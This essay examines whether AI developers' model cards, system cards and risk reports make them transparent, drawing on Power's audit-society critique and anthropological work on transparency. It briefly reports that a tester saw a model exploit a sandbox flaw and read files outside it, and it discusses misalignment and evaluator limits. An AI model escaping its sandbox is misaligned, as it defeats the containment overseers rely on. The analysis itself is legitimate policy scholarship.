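# Does voluntary AI model documentation make developers transparent? The audit-society critique and the evidence

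## What AI developers publish about their models, and who writes it

Companies that build AI models publish documents describing what a model is for, how it performed in tests, what harm it could do and what the company has done to prevent that harm. For developers of the most capable models, this documentation commonly consists of model cards, system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. Developers nearly always write these documents themselves, and customers, regulators and journalists seldom have another account as detailed.

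### From the model card to the risk report

The model card came first. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, when people who adopted a machine-learning model usually learned very little about where it failed. The researcher Joy Buolamwini, for instance, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and her later work with others showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card is a record of one or two pages, published with the model. It has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might change the model's performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

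The most important part of a model card was the test results, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender. Their sample card covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The proposal still let developers leave out the training data if they were unable to describe it, and it did not require them to reveal proprietary methods. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy therefore "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they thought it unlikely that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards.

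System cards extended documentation from the model to the product around it, including filters, interfaces and data. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and a description of the model alone will miss some of it. Meta's 22 system cards explain topics such as how Instagram ranks posts to general readers. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a long technical report, released with a new model, that describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Google publishes comparable material in what it still calls model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes".

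No authority has set what these documents must contain. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

A safety framework is a policy, not tied to any single model, in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. The developer can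 revise the policy, and Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons, among others, between its last two risk reports.

The risk report is the newest of the four. Unlike a system card, which is tied to the release of one model, a risk report covers all of a developer's models at a certain date and argues for a conclusion about the danger they pose together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's position as of 15 July. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, sets out its argument in a series of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. After the claims come a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Claude itself. Anthropic redacted the public version and keeps a fuller one.

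Some laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, now require certain developers to produce parts of this documentation. The rest is voluntary, in that developers still largely decide which tests to run, how much of the results to publish and what to conclude from them.

### How one system card came about

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are versions of the same model. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and computer security, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Making such a card involves six jobs: choosing the tests, running them, setting the pass marks, interpreting the results, editing the text and deciding on release. The chapter on biological weapons is a good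 example of how these jobs were divided.

Anthropic decided which tests to use and which to drop, although outside organisations had built several of them, including SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at companies that synthesise DNA. It says that a good score may not mean the designs would work in a laboratory. That may well be right, but Anthropic is judging a test of its own model.

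Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. For several biology tests, it used scores from an earlier snapshot of the model without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer will look less capable than it is. Panels of outside specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help, and independent experts graded a separate exercise on crop disease. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether the model could speed up AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its own tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

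Anthropic set the thresholds for these tests itself. It treats a score above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the threshold was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. The DNA test has a "low concern" threshold, which a model reaches when its designs meet all five criteria for all ten viruses by at least one method. Mythos 5.1's designs did so for one virus.

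Anthropic had to interpret these numbers to reach a verdict. It concluded that the model may have crossed the lower weapons threshold and applied the matching safeguards. It determined that the model falls short of the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The specialists' ratings fit that reading, though they were few and varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave the model's help a median rating of 2. One chemist gave it 0, while two others thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The room for interpretation is plainer in the card's test of running online influence campaigns, where a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed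 too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people instead of real ones.

Readers have noticed how much depends on this step. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a mass of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, and asked what higher score in biology would have changed the answer. Mowshowitz thought most of the resulting decisions were good, but objected to the one on automated research. In September Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its own progress. By November METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, yet Anthropic again found that the threshold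 had not been crossed. Another evaluator can reach a different conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also influenced the text that came from outside. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the version in the card. METR (2026) described the same procedure for Mythos 5.2. The sign-off means that METR accepted the final wording, but readers of the card cannot see what the first draft contained. Corrections after publication are easier to follow, at least where the developer lists them. Two days after releasing the previous model in June, Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5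 and Claude Mythos 5, and a changelog at the front records the mislabelled figures and other errors that it fixed. Anthropic also includes some unflattering material in the text it controls. The September card describes an incident in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic itself rated the severity as low.

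The last job is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to "our launch decision-making", but the company makes the decision. The card comes out alongside the model, so the public gets the evidence after that decision has been made. Anthropic took part in all six jobs and had the final say in at least four: the choice of tests, the pass marks, the overall verdict and the release. The format would have allowed it to do the other two alone.

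### Disclosure, audit and self-audit

Disclosure, the simplest of these terms, means that an organisation publishes information about itself. An audit adds a check of the organisation's claims or controls against some standard, for the benefit of people who cannot check for themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an AI audit more strictly, as rigorous verification by a third party with deep access to non-public information, covering the developer's practices as well as its models. In a self-audit, the organisation sets its own tests, runs them and reports the results.

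A system card mixes disclosures, such as the score of 0.58 on the virology questions, with the results of self-audits, such as the finding that Mythos 5.1 remains below the higher weapons threshold. That finding is a self-audit result because Anthropic wrote the threshold, gathered most of the evidence and judged whether the evidence met it.

Using an outside tester does not by itself make this an audit. METR (2026) collected evidence about what Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model from September, could do, but stated in its summary that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, came closer to auditing because they examined the internal version of the company's argument. However, they had no evidence beyond that report,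 and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Some evaluators have since gained much deeper access by working inside developers.

### What would make a developer transparent

For the purpose of judging these documents, a developer is transparent if outsiders can learn what matters about its models, check it and act on it. Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold. A customer of Fable 5.1 can learn from the card how the model did on virology questions, but cannot repeat the test, because Fable's safeguards block much of that work and several of the published biology scores come from a different snapshot. More generally, Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad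 result. Mitchell and colleagues hoped from the start that people harmed by a model might use its card to seek a remedy. Even an accurate card would fail the third condition if nobody could use it to refuse a product, press a regulator or bring a complaint.

Openness is different from transparency. An open developer releases the code, the data or the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that others can run and alter it. *ES-Trace* (2026) separates indices that score developers' transparency from those that score the release of such materials. A company may release its weights but say little about its safety tests, or keep its weights secret and publish 200 pages of documentation. Explaining a model's inner workings is different from both. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics and found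 that developers write mostly about capabilities and reliability and neglect explainability, the question of why a model gives the answers it does. Such an explanation could help an outsider check a claim about safety, but it would not reveal which results the developer had left out.

There are three broad views of what the documents achieve. The first, that they are largely ritual, draws on sociologists and anthropologists who study auditing and argue that checking reassures people whatever it uncovers. Defenders of documentation answer that an imperfect record is far better than none, and that publishing it exposes a company to questions it could otherwise avoid. Brundage and colleagues represent the third view, that the documents' value depends almost entirely on independent checking, and they compare a company that assesses itself to a pupil marking their own homework. Mitchell and colleagues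 fall between the second and third views, because they promoted the model card and in the same paper named third-party audits among the tools that would have to accompany it.

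## Michael Power's argument that audits can reassure without revealing

The view that developers' documents are largely ritual owes most to Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics who had earlier worked for an audit firm. The British think tank Demos published his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* in 1994. He expanded the argument in *The Audit Society* (1999), first published in 1997 with the subtitle *Rituals of Verification*. Power was writing about British schools, hospitals, police forces, charities and companies, which all faced new kinds of inspection at the time. He argued that governments and managers had embraced auditing with hardly any debate about whether it improved accountability or quality, and that people expected more of audits than auditors could deliver.

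Power describes a chain of mechanisms, each of which helps bring about the next. He was not writing about AI, but each mechanism should have observable effects in AI documentation if it operates there too.

Power argued mainly by example, as Compernolle notes in *La société de l'audit*, a student's summary of the French edition. Critics complained that the examples were too British and came from places where auditing was already established, and Power discussed these complaints in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024). Maltby disputes the idea of an audit society altogether in *There is no such thing as audit society*.

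### Distrust creates a demand for checks

Nobody can check everything, so every society relies on trust and turns to verification where trust is lacking. In Britain, trust seemed to be lacking everywhere. Power listed value-for-money audits, forensic audits, teaching audits, stress audits and democracy audits, among others, in *Besieged by number-crunchers*, a newspaper article that appeared on the same day as the pamphlet. Even radical critics of the government now phrased their demands as calls for audits, such as green audits and citizen audits.

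Power gave several reasons for this growth. Ministers had handed many tasks to separate agencies and needed to control them from a distance, which they could do by counting exam results or patients treated. New technologies and more closely connected markets had created risks that people wanted to believe someone was managing. A tenth of British graduates went into accountancy in the 1980s, and many of them later took its habits into other jobs. Power thought the most fundamental reason was a widespread belief that people had stopped trusting professionals.

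An audit can make that distrust worse. A teacher who faces closer inspection may learn to fool the inspectors, which seems to prove that the inspection was needed. Power compared the situation to four people loading trucks who worry so much about one of them slacking that they hire a fifth to watch. Politicians were also using accountants to tighten control over doctors and the police, even though, according to opinion polls, the public distrusted politicians and accountants far more.

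If this mechanism applies to AI developers, their documentation would grow most after events that damaged trust in them, and longer documents would not restore that trust.

### Auditors check the controls, and the work changes to suit them

Company auditors originally looked for fraud and error by checking every transaction. That became too expensive, and auditors had to choose between examining a few transactions closely and many superficially. They avoided this choice by relying on the company's own internal controls. If a company requires two people to approve each payment and keeps a record of their signatures, an auditor can test whether the procedure works and look at only a sample of the payments. Power called this the "control of control".

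After this change, the auditor reports mainly on the quality of a system, and only indirectly on whatever the system is meant to protect. The company also takes part in its own audit, because it designs the controls and keeps the records that the auditor examines. Auditors outside finance adopted the same approach. BS5750, a British standard for quality assurance, spread from business into universities and schools. A certificate under such a standard means that an organisation has procedures for managing quality and follows them, so a school can hold one even if its lessons are dull.

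If AI documentation follows the pattern Power describes, developers will describe their testing procedures, safeguards and approval processes at length, and outside reviewers will check whether a company followed its process more often than they find out how its models behave.

An auditor of systems needs records to inspect, and organisations without suitable records have to create them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power describes organisations as "made auditable" when they set up control systems and reporting structures so that outsiders can observe and evaluate them. Value-for-money audits officially aimed to judge economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Auditors can express the first two as costs and outputs, but effectiveness, such as whether a hospital improves its patients' lives, is ambiguous and depends on local circumstances, so it tended to receive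 less weight.

British universities have had a similar experience, and must now also report on the social and economic effects of their research. One of these reports, submitted as evidence to the national assessment known as the REF, describes the influence of Power's own critique of auditing. It includes his finding that value-for-money auditing promised to examine outcomes but tended to measure outputs and cost.

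An organisation can respond to such pressure through what Power calls decoupling or colonisation. In decoupling, it keeps the audit separate from the real work. Staff produce the paperwork that auditors want and carry on as before, so the audit is harmless but uninformative. In colonisation, the audit's measures come to determine how the work is done. The auditor then reports something true about an organisation that has changed in order to score well. Many of the people involved know that the numbers distort what they do. Power later argued that they keep producing them because repetition forms a habit, and staff who assemble the same records year after year come to treat the results as plain facts about performance.

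A developer under this kind of pressure would focus on dangers that benchmarks can measure. It would also either keep safety testing separate from product decisions or shape its models to suit the tests.

### What readers of an audit cannot see

A financial audit usually produces a short opinion in standard wording. Readers do not learn from it which records the auditor sampled, what the auditor and the managers argued about, or how close the decision was. Power calls this the essential obscurity of audit. As Compernolle summarises the idea, auditors' tools are fairly simple, the result depends on judgement, and nobody, including the auditors, knows how much certainty a given amount of work produces. Investors usually have no direct way to find out whether an audit was any good, so they go by the firm's reputation. The obscurity also protects the profession, because if anyone could specify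 exactly what work produces a given degree of certainty, non-auditors could do it too.

If system cards were obscure in the same way, they would contain scores and verdicts but lack what a reader needs to tell a thorough test from a weak one, such as the effort behind it, the results the developer dropped and the disagreements over the verdict.

Obscurity helps sustain the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor claims to establish. Most people expect auditors to catch fraud, but the profession moved away from that aim over the first half of the twentieth century. Auditors now have the more modest task of giving an opinion on a company's financial statements. Power argues that the gap lasts because both the public and auditors get something from it, not just because the public misunderstands audits.

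Auditors benefit from the public's higher expectation because it adds to the value of their work. If everybody thought of an audit as an expert's judgement based on samples, companies would pay less for it and lawmakers would have less reason to require it. The same expectation leads the public to blame auditors when a fraud comes to light, which gives them a reason to word their opinions cautiously. The public benefits because people can deposit money in a bank without investigating it first, and regulators benefit because they can rely on a check they did not have to carry out. These benefits are real as long as the bank is sound. Financial regulation in Britain depended so heavily on auditors that a loss of confidence in them would have spread to the regulators, who therefore had their own reasons not to dwell on the limits of auditing.

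AI would have its own expectations gap if the public took a system card as a finding that a model was safe, while the developer and its outside testers claimed only to have run certain tests.

Because of this gap, the existence of an audit can reassure people regardless of what the auditor found. Power wrote that audits offer a "comforting illusion" that people can understand and manage things which may be beyond anyone's control. When a hospital announces that it has passed an audit, the announcement can replace discussion of what the auditors examined and found. According to Compernolle, the book concludes that the spread of auditing cuts off dialogue, and so limits both transparency and democracy, because the public has to trust the audit. Auditing shifts power from the people who do the work to the people who check it, and the public gains little.

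Power complained that people automatically took critics of audit for defenders of secretive privileges. He later added that transparency is such a vague ideal that it survives criticism of the practices adopted in its name, even where they lead to opacity and control by specialists. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, and the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas have also explored this paradox. Power's claim that audits pacify people is probably the hardest part of his argument to document, because it concerns questions that people do not ask.

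If AI documentation had pacified journalists, customers and officials, they would often mention that a system card existed or that outsiders had tested the model, but seldom mention a result.

### The collapse of BCCI

Power thought that repeated public failures did little to weaken support for auditing. He pointed to the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud.

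BCCI had an opaque structure, with important parts of the group in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Its auditor was Price Waterhouse, then one of the six largest accountancy firms. For 1987, 1988 and 1989, the firm's Cayman Islands office gave unqualified opinions, meaning it approved the accounts without reservations. The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain, relied on the auditors and left the leading role to the Luxembourg authorities for too long. The government acknowledged in a statement to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1992) that the Bank had not grasped the scale of the fraud until Price Waterhouse reported on it in June 1991. Regulators shut BCCI on 5 July.

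Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated the affair, concluded that the Bank had not pursued the truth about BCCI rigorously enough. The Independent reported his finding that it had come to rely "to an excessive extent" on Price Waterhouse, although it could not delegate its duty to supervise. In October 1992 the government accepted all of his recommendations. According to a written answer in Hansard, one of them was a legal duty on banks' auditors to report to the Bank of England, which gave auditors a bigger role even though the inquiry had criticised the Bank for relying on them too much.

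Power saw a general pattern in this, which he called the dialectic of failure. Each scandal appears to be the fault of a particular bank or firm, so auditing in general keeps its reputation. Regulators and the profession then negotiate new rules, auditing becomes more formal, and public expectations recover until the next scandal. Power wrote that few people had questioned the role of audit itself after BCCI or the collapse of Robert Maxwell's business empire, and that the usual response was to call for more auditing.

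The disciplinary case lasted nearly 15 years. The trade magazine Accountancy Age reported in *BCCI* that a watchdog fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, with costs of £825,000. The watchdog found that all three opinions were inappropriate because the audits had not properly disclosed BCCI's relationship with another Cayman Islands group. The firm's chairman replied that BCCI had deceived it, and noted that Bingham had doubted whether other auditors in the same position would have acted very differently. Bingham's remark defended the firm, but it also supports Power's argument. If most competent auditors would have approved the accounts, the problem was what bank audits could detect, and fining one firm would not change that.

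Other facts fit Power's reading less well. Auditors did eventually uncover the fraud. The government's statement described communication between supervisors, auditors and shareholders as poor, and a duty to report to the Bank of England was a sensible remedy. Bingham also openly criticised the Bank's dependence on auditors, so it is an exaggeration to say that the role of audit went unquestioned. Adding audits after a failure can be a ritual or can fix a real weakness, and to tell which, one has to know whether anybody asked if an audit could have caught the problem.

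The same mechanism would apply in AI if a model caused harm that its documentation did not cover, and the developer or lawmakers responded with more tests and longer reports without asking whether such tests could have detected the danger.

### Two styles of accountability

Power did not oppose holding people to account. *The Audit Explosion* contrasts two styles of doing so. In the first, outside bodies assume that trust is low and have private experts judge an organisation from a distance and after the event, using numbers and often a single measure. In the second, people close to the work examine it while it is going on, using several kinds of evidence, much of it qualitative, and there is room for trust, professional autonomy and public discussion. For example, a hospital might send its costs per patient to a national body under the first style, while under the second its doctors might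 review difficult cases together and take questions from patients and local residents.

Power thought Britain had gone too far towards the first style, but he did not want to abolish it. He wrote that the country needed audits, often very demanding ones, because public bodies and businesses tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected that a narrow idea of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, and he asked for "a better balance between doing and policing". His thesis is therefore harder to prove or refute with single cases, since it allows for both audits that uncover something useful and audits that don't. It is more informative to look at whether a formal check has replaced other ways of finding out, such as direct questioning.

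By 2019 Power had gone further, arguing that auditing is not inherently harmful and can even strengthen the values it threatens to distort. Health economists, for example, had long promoted the idea of a cost of patient care, but hospitals could not act on it until accountants worked out how to calculate one. The figure then gave managers something to discuss and change. In Power's view, accounting for a value therefore makes it more visible and gives it practical force, but risks reducing it to whatever the record contains. A published safety score might similarly give safety a standing within an AI company that a general promise would not, but staff could then come to care more about the score than about safety.

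### Audit culture and the accountancy firms

The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2015) extended this argument in *Audit Culture Revisited*, where they acknowledge Power as one of the first scholars to analyse the rise of auditing. They use the term "audit culture" for settings where the principles and techniques of financial accounting have become a central way of organising life, and they are equally interested in its effects on individuals and on institutions.

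Their history starts well before 1980s Britain. In 1817 the new head of the West Point military academy in the United States had instructors test cadets daily and mark them on a seven-point scale. A cadet's final mark determined how prestigious his first posting would be. Graduates took the method into railways, armouries and industrial companies. At Ford in the twentieth century, managers competed to meet numerical targets, and one of them admitted that supervisors cared only about output, even if they had to subvert the company's own quality controls. This is colonisation in Power's sense, and it happened at a private company without government inspectors.

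Shore and Wright name five effects of audit. The first, "domaining", occurs when accounting techniques move into new fields and reorganise them. Second, audit classifies people and organisations by rank. Third, it has individualising and totalising effects, placing each person under the same system of measurement as the whole organisation. Fourth, it changes governance, as people begin to manage themselves by the measure. Fifth, it has perverse effects when people improve the measure at the expense of the work. Shore and Wright also object that measurement can make political choices look like technical matters for experts, which takes them out of public debate.

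Shore and Wright also give the Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the successor to Price Waterhouse) a much larger role than Power did, though he had mentioned the growing supply of accountants. Measuring, ranking and benchmarking have become a profitable industry, and its firms gain when more activities are audited. Power has made a similar point about professional service firms, which turned the basic elements of auditing into new advisory services. Commercial interest helps explain why auditing keeps spreading despite so much criticism, since some of the organisations best placed to judge its value also sell it.

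The breadth of "audit culture" as a concept is a weakness as well as a strength. Shore and Wright's examples include countries' credit ratings, smiley-face buttons in airport toilets and a condom manufacturer's survey of sexual satisfaction. They say, reasonably, that these practices share only a family resemblance and that their effects vary from place to place. Showing that a practice belongs to audit culture therefore does not establish that it does harm. The claim about commercial interest is easier to test. If it applied to AI, a paid industry of evaluators and advisers would grow up around the documentation, help developers prepare for the same assessments it carried out, and campaign for more of them.

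## Why anthropologists say that making things visible also hides them

Power complained that audits often fail to show the public what it wants to know. Some anthropologists go further and argue that publishing information can hide things. Strathern, an anthropologist at Cambridge, made an influential version of this argument in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, which began as a talk in Zurich in 1999. If the argument is right, a longer system card will not necessarily leave outsiders better informed, and might leave them worse off.

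### Mount Hagen and the research assessment

Strathern asked, "what does visibility conceal?" People who call for transparency usually assume that they cannot see something only because nobody has shown it to them yet, so more disclosure would fill any gap. Strathern approached her question through Mount Hagen, in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where she had studied gift exchange.

At ceremonies there, the men of one clan group decorated themselves, paraded before a crowd in full daylight and handed over wealth to another group. These payments may have begun as reparations after wars, but the aim became to give so much that the recipients would struggle to match it later. Spectators could see how much wealth and how many men the donors had assembled, and they compared the gift with what the donors had promised. They also studied the men's decorations, because Hageners took a man's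 outward appearance to show what was inside him. Nobody announced a verdict, so the donors learned only gradually, from how people behaved over the following months, whether they had made an impression.

Much of the activity behind the display stayed out of sight. Each man had his own exchange partners, negotiated with them in secret and did not know the extent of anyone else's dealings. After the ceremony the recipients took the wealth home, hid it and invested it in the same way, and some years later they became donors themselves. Hageners believed that wealth had to be hidden for a time to grow. They were also sceptical of displays, which they treated as claims that might turn out to be false.

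Strathern compared this with the Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of academics rated the research of British university departments about every four years, and universities gained or lost money according to the ratings. Departments submitted selected publications, figures on graduate students and research grants, and an account of their research policy. Strathern observed that in both Hagen and Britain, the audience judged people on what those people had chosen to reveal. The people being judged also supplied some of the standards. Hageners measured donors against the promises the donors had made, and a separate British assessment of teaching measured each department against its own aims. An AI developer that tests a model against thresholds it wrote itself is in much the same position.

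The research assessors could not see how well colleagues worked together, what experience they had built up or how older scholars passed on their skills. The value of some research becomes clear only after several generations of scholars, too late for a four-year assessment cycle. Strathern saw a difference between the two cases, because Hageners put their decorations away afterwards and went back to working in private, whereas British universities had to go on producing records. She doubted that people could work well under constant exposure, and cited Georgina Born's study of IRCAM, a French institute for computer music. Managers there promoted openness and many researchers believed in it, but researchers sometimes worked at night so that colleagues would not interrupt or oversee them.

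### Indicators that the insiders do not believe

Strathern says academics accept that they should account for their work but regard the indicators as artificial. She writes that "everyone knows" the exercise tests how well a department's activities lend themselves to auditing. The assessors are academics too and have the same doubts. She concludes that "realities are knowingly eclipsed", so it is hard to call the result a deception.

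Academics who doubted the indicators still adapted their work to them because money depended on the results. In 1996 a magazine for university managers wrote approvingly of institutions that changed their policies to maximise their results. Scholars aimed for journal articles and full-length books, which scored well, and Strathern complained that new journals were proliferating and publishers were rushing out underprepared books. A department that thought the measure silly would still have lost out by ignoring it while its rivals complied.

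Strathern called her article experimental, and her evidence about British universities comes largely from what academics commonly said about them. She acknowledged that part of her account still lacked support from anthropological research on universities. The word "everyone" may also be too broad. Staff may know how little a rating establishes, but a school-leaver choosing a university or a minister reading the results may not. Ratings can therefore still mislead people outside the institution, which is one way Power's expectations gap could persist.

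### More information, less understanding and less trust

Strathern adapted her title from Tsoukas's *The Tyranny of Light* (1997), which argues more generally against the belief that information makes a society easier to understand and govern. Tsoukas uses "information" to mean descriptions that people have detached from their setting so that they can store, send and compare them. A hospital can report its readmission rate to a ministry, for example, but the rate leaves out what the nurses know about why patients came back. People then start to discuss the figures instead of what they describe, so a debate about crime becomes a debate about crime rates, and concern about the quality of schools becomes an argument over league tables. Tsoukas argues that people can therefore have more information but understand less.

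Tsoukas also argues that more information can reduce trust in experts. In 1995 a British health service official proposed putting cameras in operating theatres to record surgeons' mistakes. Some doctors feared that patients would lose faith in them on learning that theatres were often relaxed places, with loud rock music and jokes, some at the patient's expense. Music may help a surgeon who operates for eight hours a day, but a patient may take it for carelessness. A camera records the music but not the skill and habits that would explain it. Each new detail therefore gives outsiders another chance to misread what they see and lose some of the trust that experts need to do their work.

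This example is weaker than it looks, because Tsoukas reports what some doctors feared would happen and has no evidence from a hospital that installed cameras. A loss of trust also doesn't always come from misunderstanding. A patient who hears surgeons joking about them may understand the situation correctly, and BCCI's depositors would have been better off trusting their bank less. Similarly, someone who reads in Anthropic's September card that Mythos 5.1 got out of its sandbox may be right to trust the model less. Disclosure should be judged by whether it brings people's trust closer to what the evidence justifies, and Tsoukas gives no way of measuring that.

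### How a council could score better by serving residents worse

Tsoukas's third paradox is that officials who collect more information may govern less well. His example comes from September 1992, when the Audit Commission, a body appointed by the British government, proposed 152 indicators of how well councils performed, with results that councils would have to publish in the press. *Councils to face Citizen's Charter efficiency test* (Cohen, 1992) reports that the minister responsible promised that the public would for the first time have readily accessible information about local standards.

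Margaret Hodge, a Labour politician and vice-chairman of an association of city councils, objected to the plan in The Independent's *Flood of information may prove deceptive*. She cited a council whose elderly residents had said they would rather have a freezer and a microwave than a daily food delivery from a home help, a council worker who assists people in their homes. The proposed indicator counted home helps per thousand inhabitants, so a council with 200,000 inhabitants and 1,000 home helps would score 5. If it bought the appliances and cut 300 posts, its residents would get what they asked for, but its score would fall to 3.5. A neighbouring council that ignored the same request would still score 5 and rank higher. Hodge warned that the council that had bought the appliances might be tempted to drop its policy and hire more home helps.

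Tsoukas explains the problem as a confusion between two levels: what residents want and the figure that officials use to represent it. Managers who treat the two as the same will change the service when residents complain and change it back when the league table comes out. Eventually they are managing the table, which was meant to help them manage the service.

Nobody in this chain of retellings reported a council that had hired unwanted home helps. Before any table existed, Hodge predicted that councils would be tempted to do this, and she spoke for councils that disliked the idea of being ranked. Tsoukas asks readers to imagine the case, and Strathern repeats it, from an earlier work by Tsoukas, as an illustration of the absurd. The example shows how an indicator could distort a service, but not how often that happened.

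The commission first planned a main report for the general public with about 20 of the most interesting indicators, some of them in league tables, and an appendix for the rest. After councils protested, it produced three volumes and an appendix an inch thick, according to *Domesday's child gets mixed reception* in Tes, an education magazine. The short version would have left more out, but more people might have read it. When the second year's results appeared, The Independent reported that many of the worst councils had improved while average ones on the whole had not. This suggests, but does not prove, that publication helped where services were poorest. Councils with unusually bad results tend to do better the next year anyway, and the indicators could not show whether a council had improved its services or only its scores.

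### Choosing what outsiders see

The commission had no obvious reason to hide anything, but a company that reports on itself often has one. Flyverbom (2016), in *Transparency*, describes corporate openness as a way of managing what people see. Someone decides what to disclose, to whom, and what to keep back. The direction in which information flows determines who watches and who is watched. Readers have to interpret what they receive, usually without knowing how the company put it together.

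For example, Google voluntarily publishes Transparency Reports that show where governments have asked it to remove information or have blocked the internet. Flyverbom accepts that this information is important, but argues that it draws attention to what governments do and away from the role of Google and its industry. Google began to discuss the reports' limits only after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It then explained that, according to the US Justice Department, the law prevented it from disclosing some national security requests. Google may have had no choice about omitting those requests, but it could have told readers earlier that some were missing. Readers found out because of a leak of other documents, which suggests that a remedy for selective publication may be more publication, from a source the company does not control.

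Flyverbom makes a similar point about Facebook's privacy settings. The settings let users decide which other users can see a post, but give them little control over what Facebook does with their data. Flyverbom says that none of this is an argument for less transparency, and that disclosure can help fight corruption and misconduct.

Garsten, an anthropologist who studied how companies talk about their social responsibilities, describes a more deliberate form of concealment. In a keynote address, *The Corporate Gaze* (2008), Garsten called it a "lightning rod" strategy, in which a company publicises its best practices to draw attention away from a sensitive issue. The address does not name a company that did so, but it describes a conference in Miami where hundreds of business leaders discussed ethical dilemmas, including how to disclose bad decisions or hide them from the public. Participants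 thought transparency worked best when it was voluntary. Garsten also cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's remark that what is legible to some people may be dark to others. For example, anyone who opens a system card can see a table of virology scores, but mainly people who know the tests can understand it. Unlike Power, Garsten thinks that openness can also invite trust.

The anthropologist Jonathan Larson applied Strathern's question to European education policy in Anthropology News (2026). Larson found many newsletters, videos and public tours, but in 2025 two European bodies withdrew invitations to watch their meetings, in one case when Larson was already in the room. Larson accepts that officials sometimes need privacy to work out ideas before defending them in public. Officials kept these meetings from view by closing them, not through the publications, but the publications may have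 made it easier for them to regard themselves as transparent while doing so.

People outside an institution often suspect that its disclosures also hide things. *Transparency and Conspiracy* (West and Sanders 2003) collects ethnographic studies of such suspicion. Power did not look more transparent to less privileged people after the Cold War, although many commentators declared that it was more transparent than ever. The contributors ask who believes in conspiracies or occult forces and why. They refuse to dismiss these beliefs as irrational, because such beliefs can draw attention to real contradictions in the official account.

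These studies don't fit easily with Power's view that checking reassures people. Both may be right about different groups, since an investor who benefits from an institution has more reason to accept its account than someone it has repeatedly failed. But a critic who expects transparency to falsely reassure some people and make others suspicious can explain almost any reaction to it. To make the critique testable, critics have to say in advance which readers a document will reassure.

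### From councils to algorithms

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) apply these doubts to computing. They object to the assumption that people who can see inside an algorithm will understand it and can then hold someone to account for it. They list ten limits to this ideal of transparency.

Several of the limits concern the people who are meant to use the information. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it leaves individuals with the heavy burden of finding and interpreting the facts themselves. Little good evidence shows that disclosure builds trust. Calls for disclosure can also suggest a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness, when the useful question is who needs to know what.

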